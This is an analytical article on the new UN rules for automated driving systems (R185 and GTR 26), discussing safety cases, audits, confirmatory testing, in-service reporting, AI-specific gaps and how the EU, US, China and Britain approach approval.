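WP.29, UNECE's forum on vehicle rules, voted on the same requirements twice, once under each of two international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU countries, Japan and South Korea, accept one another's approvals. A manufacturer with German approval can therefore sell the same vehicle in Japan without further checks. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada and has no mutual recognition. Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, describes such regulations as non-binding templates because each country decides whether to write them into its own law.

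*First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, and that 13 countries voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement. It also reports that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States had 8,000 vehicles in 2025. Neither country is a party to the 1958 agreement, so R185 will not directly govern these fleets.

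R185 is also not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) treaty notice dated 30 July, the parties have six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, object. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to apply about a month after the vote, which is too early for R185.

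The rules cover systems at Level 3 and above in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations, partly so they still work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

### What the manufacturer submits

A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for developing, testing, releasing and monitoring its driving software. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the January draft, explains that these procedures must cover the vehicle's whole life and undergo regular internal and external audits. An auditor could check, for example, whether the company has a procedure for finding out what else changes when engineers alter the prediction software. Waymo's August 2025 release, which led to the school-bus recall, needed such a check. But a company can follow a good procedure and still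 miss a fault, so passing an audit is weak evidence of how a particular release will behave on the road.

In the safety case, the manufacturer describes the particular system's ODD and argues from evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The January draft required an independent person to review the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation pointed out that the draft did not specify whether that person could work for the manufacturer. It wants to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, which would protect trade secrets. But an internal reviewer's employer would benefit from a favourable review, so an authority would have good reason to give that review less weight.

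The test evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, another law firm's summary, notes that no single method is sufficient. Authorities also examine how the manufacturer chose its scenarios, to see whether they cover all reasonably foreseeable conditions. The Alliance objects, as it does with simulation, that the draft does not specify how much would be enough.

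After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report certain events. Each vehicle must also carry a recorder that stores safety-related data in a standard format, and the manufacturer must supply the information needed to interpret the data.

At a meeting in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Each of the first three therefore involves a decision for which the rules set no numerical criterion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the record of the meeting.

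| The manufacturer supplies | The assessor's task | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Audit the company's procedures | How often to audit, and who is qualified to do it |
| Safety case | Review its claims, arguments and evidence | How safely a competent and careful driver drives |
| Results from simulation, track and road | Judge whether the tests are credible, and ask for more if necessary | How many scenarios are enough |
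| In-service reports | Compare events on the road with the safety case | Which events without a crash show an unreasonable risk |

The Alliance commented on the January draft, and the forum still had some provisions to settle in March. The last amendments before the vote mostly corrected numbering and references, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but they also changed the requirements on fallback and data recording. Some of the Alliance's objections may therefore no longer apply.

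### What an assessor can test or refuse

Under R185, the approval authority decides whether to grant approval. It can audit the company, question whether a simulator is credible, ask for demonstrations or more tests, and refuse approval if the safety case does not convince it. It does not have to prove that the vehicle is dangerous. For a US recall, by contrast, NHTSA needs evidence of a specific defect, usually from vehicles already on the road.

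An authority can also run confirmatory tests itself. In the draft for the 1998 agreement, these tests were optional for each country, and the draft did not define the scenarios precisely. The Alliance prefers that authorities audit the manufacturer's own tests, to avoid duplicating work. Such an audit costs less, but it can only cover scenarios that the manufacturer thought of.

Confirmatory tests are much better at exposing a bad system than at confirming a good one. Suppose an assessor runs 20 independent track tests in which a dummy steps off a kerb. A car that fails to slow beforehand in 10% of such tests would fail at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time. A car that fails in 1% of them would pass all 20 about 82% of the time, even though its failure rate is ten times what the kerb safety case allows. The assessor would therefore still depend on the manufacturer's evidence for the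 99.9% claim.

The text of R185 also has gaps. In October 2026, the UK listed requirements that have no matching assessment provision and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). When a requirement has no assessment provision, assessors have to judge compliance without an agreed method, so two authorities could reach different results from the same evidence.

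These differences matter because countries recognise each other's approvals. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle. The UK's representative answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval. Mutual recognition spares manufacturers dozens of repeated assessments, but it also gives them a reason to apply to the least demanding authority. The European Commission proposed in October to harmonise how authorities audit safety management systems, which would reduce that incentive.

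Some companies develop a driving system and sell it to several carmakers. The UK and its vehicle approval agency have suggested approving such a system as a separate unit, as authorities already do with lights and tyres, so that assessors need not repeat the same work for every car model. However, a driving system depends on the car's brakes, sensor positions and tyres far more than a headlamp does. The UK accepts in its paper that the requirements are hard to divide, that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and that legal responsibility would be unclear, and therefore still proposes validating the system in complete vehicles.

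### How safe is a competent and careful driver?

The central requirement is that the system be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The draft also contained duties such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (quoted by Sidley), but it gave no figures. The Alliance considers the collision duty unachievable as written, because sensors can be blocked and other road users can behave unpredictably. It also objects that the comparison with a human driver has no defined baseline, and here it can cite NHTSA, which wrote in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards did not yet exist.

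The forum is preparing a guidance document to help authorities interpret the rules in the same way. In May, the UK proposed adding that each manufacturer should explain how it applies the comparison. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal would accept several approaches, including comparing the system with a reference driver and looking at its behaviour.

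The choice of reference driver can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A reference driver who responds within 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² stops just in time, but one who takes 1.5 seconds to respond hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. A manufacturer that chose the slower-reacting driver could argue that a system that crashed in the same way meets the standard. An assessment of behaviour could instead check whether the car slowed before the pedestrian stepped out, as a careful driver would. Both reference drivers would fail that assessment because they approached at 50 km/h.

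Manufacturers may have sound reasons to define a careful driver differently, since driving customs and speeds vary between countries. But if each company uses its own definition, "as safe as a careful driver" can mean something different in every safety case. Authorities could limit this by agreeing on one reference driver for common conflicts and requiring a manufacturer to justify using one that reacts more slowly.

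### Reports from vehicles in service

The rules divide reportable events into critical and significant occurrences. Manufacturers must promptly notify authorities of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on both kinds, and report wider trends periodically. These reports continue the assessment after approval, when the fleet begins to meet more rare situations than any test programme can.

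The definitions are disputed. According to the Alliance, the draft's injury threshold of "medical attention" could include somebody who gets a bandage from a pharmacy, and its tow-away threshold could include a car with a broken sensor after a light bump. The Alliance wants thresholds that match NHTSA's existing crash-reporting order. In October, the UK also found the definition of a critical occurrence logically inconsistent. If manufacturers read the definitions differently, one company may file more reports than another only because it reports more carefully.

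Reports limited to injuries and damage would also miss some of the most useful evidence, because most of the Waymo cars that passed school buses or drove into closed freeway lanes did not hit anything. A proposed explanation of the rules in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a reportable performance issue more broadly, as a deviation, degradation or limitation that affects driving within the ODD and presents an unreasonable risk. On a plain reading, this covers a car that passes a stopped school bus without a collision.

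Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, wants reports to include the circumstances of each event, including whether the vehicle had left its ODD, whether a system had failed and whether a remote worker was involved. Information about remote workers would have been essential in the Austin school-bus case of January 2026. Consumer Reports also asks for the number of miles driven with the system active, which NHTSA's crash reports lack.

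The European Commission would add leading indicators, which measure risky behaviour before it leads to crashes. It tested some of them on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88%, and the estimated time to collision did so with an AUROC of 83%. If the distances in crashes and in normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of normal driving would catch about half of the crashes.

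This is too imprecise to predict an individual crash, but it could help compare releases. If a new release follows other cars more closely, the company could see the change within days, long before crash counts could reveal it. But the dataset comes from human drivers, and a distance that is risky for them may be safe for a system that reacts faster. The indicator would also miss school-bus violations, since the car could keep a safe distance from everything around it while breaking the law.

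GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists two further Commission proposals from October that aim to ensure that reports lead to action. One would require a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, as Waymo's freeway incidents did. The other would explicitly link in-service findings to corrective action and a review of the approval.

### AI in the rules

R185 applies to any technology, so a hand-written planner, a diffusion model and an end-to-end network must all meet the same requirements. The Sidley and Inside Global Tech accounts of the drafts describe no requirement specific to AI or to software that learns after deployment.

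The draft included a statement on the use of AI. In December 2025, the supplier association CLEPA and the carmaker association OICA submitted a paper to UNECE titled "Clarification of statement on use of artificial intelligence". GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper among the documents related to the draft, which the working party then amended and approved.

Learning after deployment would be very hard to fit into an approval system. If each car in a fleet of 3,000 kept training its own network, the fleet could soon be running 3,000 different networks, none of which the authority had assessed. One car's crash record would be uncertain evidence about the next car. If the network stays fixed between releases, as in Waymo's process, regulators must decide which releases need a new assessment.

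In October, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate a company's procedures for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would not need special tests for AI products or have to re-approve every updated model. Re-approving every release would be impractical if a company issues one every few months. But the school-bus fault arose from such an update, and a procedure that allowed it through would have looked acceptable until September 2025. A reasonable compromise would be to re-assess an update when it changes the car's behaviour in many scenes, or in a few particularly dangerous ones. The next phase of the UN work is due to cover system updates and their thresholds, and should produce proposals by January 2029.

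That agenda also includes end-to-end systems. Japan argued in October that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but that investigators may be unable to see why a system made a decision, reproduce that decision or find the root cause of a crash. It proposed identifying the issues first, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then drafting amendments. At least initially under R185, authorities will therefore have to decide for themselves how much explanation to demand for an end-to-end system.

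Approval authorities may not be well prepared to assess AI. When the UK and Germany proposed a UN group on AI in March 2025, they warned that these authorities and their technical services "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop AI for safety-critical functions, according to a summary of the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). They gave this as a reason for creating the group, so it is not one of the group's findings. The gap remained a year later, when Sweden's representative pointed out that somebody still needed to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

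The group originally planned one year for the work. By June 2026 it had compiled literature, definitions and examples of AI in vehicles but had not finished its main reference document (GlobalAutoRegs, *AI informal group status report to WP.29*, 2026). The forum extended the deadline to June 2027. A draft from August covers the risks at each stage, from specification and data to operation, and matches them with practices from existing standards, including ISO/PAS 8800 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In November, small groups were still rewriting the introduction and two of the main sections.

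The guidance on R185 is further along than the AI document. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 for its possible adoption. Manufacturers can apply under R185 about two months before that, and about five months before the AI document is due. The secretary of the UN working party told AFP that some of them "are already in the starting blocks". The first approvals could therefore set precedents on AI before authorities have agreed on what to look for.

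### Four national routes

The major markets differ most in who examines the evidence before a driverless vehicle enters service.

| | Before driverless use | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU | An authority approves the vehicle type | EU regulation in force since 2022; R185 expected to follow |
| United States | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle; some states require permits | No federal standard for automated driving; voluntary guidance under consultation |
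| China | The vehicle type must meet a mandatory national standard | Applies to new types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028 |
| Britain | The government authorises the vehicle as self-driving | Full system planned for the second half of 2027 |

The EU already combines the two kinds of evidence. The European Commission's 2022 regulation, whose current version dates from March 2026, sets performance requirements and tests. Because automated driving is so complex, the regulation also requires documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk over its lifetime. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add R185 to this framework soon.

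The EU's AI Act affects vehicles only indirectly. It exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of its direct obligations for high-risk AI. But when the Commission writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An approval authority therefore assesses a prediction network under vehicle law, and the AI Act will change that assessment only when the Commission amends the vehicle rules.

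US federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether they comply, but a safety case has no objective pass mark. The Alliance suggests that NHTSA could require manufacturers to keep the documents and could audit them, without approving vehicles in advance. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement should begin the process of adopting a new regulation into its own law or explain in writing why it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

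NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027 on possible chapters about safety cases, roadworks, remote assistance and other subjects. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's powers over automated vehicles and replace the states' differing rules with a federal framework. For now, the main federal evidence comes from crash reports and defect investigations, such as the query into whether Waymo's school-bus repair was adequate. This evidence is hard to dispute because it concerns real failures, but it is available only after the public has faced the risk.

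China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. For example, if the user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe state and be capable of changing lanes to do so. An assessor can check this requirement on a test track far more easily than whether a system is "competent and careful".

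Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same words as the UN rules. It requires the government to publish safety principles under which authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and regulators can investigate and penalise it after authorisation. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot services from spring 2026 and bring in the full system in the second half of 2027. Much will depend on how precise the principles are, because the Act does not define a careful and competent driver in numbers either.

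### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected. The dispute concerns driver assistance, so it is not a precedent for R185. Under UNECE Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance systems, the driver remains responsible. One of the main risks with these systems is that drivers rely on them too much.

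The evidence therefore has to cover the driver and the software together. Suppose a supervised system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers correct 99 of every 100. A crash then occurs about once in a million miles. If drivers grow used to the system and correct only 95 of every 100, crashes become five times as frequent, although the software is unchanged. A short trial with attentive test drivers would not reveal this. To judge such an approval, outsiders need to know how often ordinary drivers had to intervene, how quickly they did so, and whether their reactions slowed over months of use.

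The same system would crash every 10,000 miles if nobody corrected its mistakes. To use its supervised miles in an R185 safety case, a company would have to report every intervention and estimate what would have happened without it.

The Netherlands and the Council agree on Level 3 systems, which hand control back to a human. With Canada, Finland and Norway, they proposed several amendments to the UN rules this autumn. One would require the system to keep control of the vehicle until the handover is complete. Another would require it to bring the vehicle to a safe state if the user is not properly engaged when the handover time runs out.

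### Flexible safety cases or prescribed tests

Supporters of flexible rules argue that no fixed list of tests can suit a freeway lorry, a city robotaxi and a low-speed shuttle alike. AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor vehicle administrators, backs performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir praises the UN rules for being technology-neutral and says they will prevent fragmented approaches.

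Developers can tune a neural network to any published list of scenarios, which is another reason to prefer safety cases to prescribed tests. A safety case at least requires the developer to explain why its evidence should apply beyond the scenarios tested, and an assessor can challenge that explanation. The developer can also use new methods as soon as they exist, while prescribed tests might take years to change.

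A safety case is an argument written by the company that wants to sell the vehicle, which is one reason to prescribe tests. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment a safety case could become a "documentation exercise", and it wants enforceable standards, independent verification and accessible data. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 US adults, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 79% supported a "vision test" of whether the vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human would. The survey measures public expectations and doesn't establish which tests would make vehicles safer.

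Carmakers and consumer advocates both want objective, scenario-based criteria. The Alliance wants them because its members need to know when they have complied. The two sides disagree about who should check compliance and who should see the results. The Alliance opposes review before deployment, which it says could delay safer technology, and claims that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth. It has an interest in a lighter procedure, but the UK and Germany's warning about auditing AI gives some support to its claim about capacity. Limited capacity is also a reason to use fixed tests, because an authority can run them without first understanding the whole system.

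A small set of fixed tests would work well as a minimum alongside the safety case. Authorities could require every system that drives on ordinary streets to stop for a school bus or its local equivalent, stay out of a coned-off lane, and slow for a pedestrian at a kerb. They could publish the types of test but keep the exact layouts secret, so that developers could not train on them. A failure would be a clear reason to refuse approval, while a pass would only allow the assessment of the safety case to continue. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, takes a similarly limited view of the UN rules, calling them the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

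Public evidence need not expose much of a company's technology. The Alliance is right that a full safety case contains trade secrets, such as details of suppliers and test methods. But a manufacturer could publish its mileage, its crashes, how many stopped school buses its cars encountered and how many they passed illegally. It could also publish the response time and braking of its reference driver, so that anyone could see how careful that driver is.
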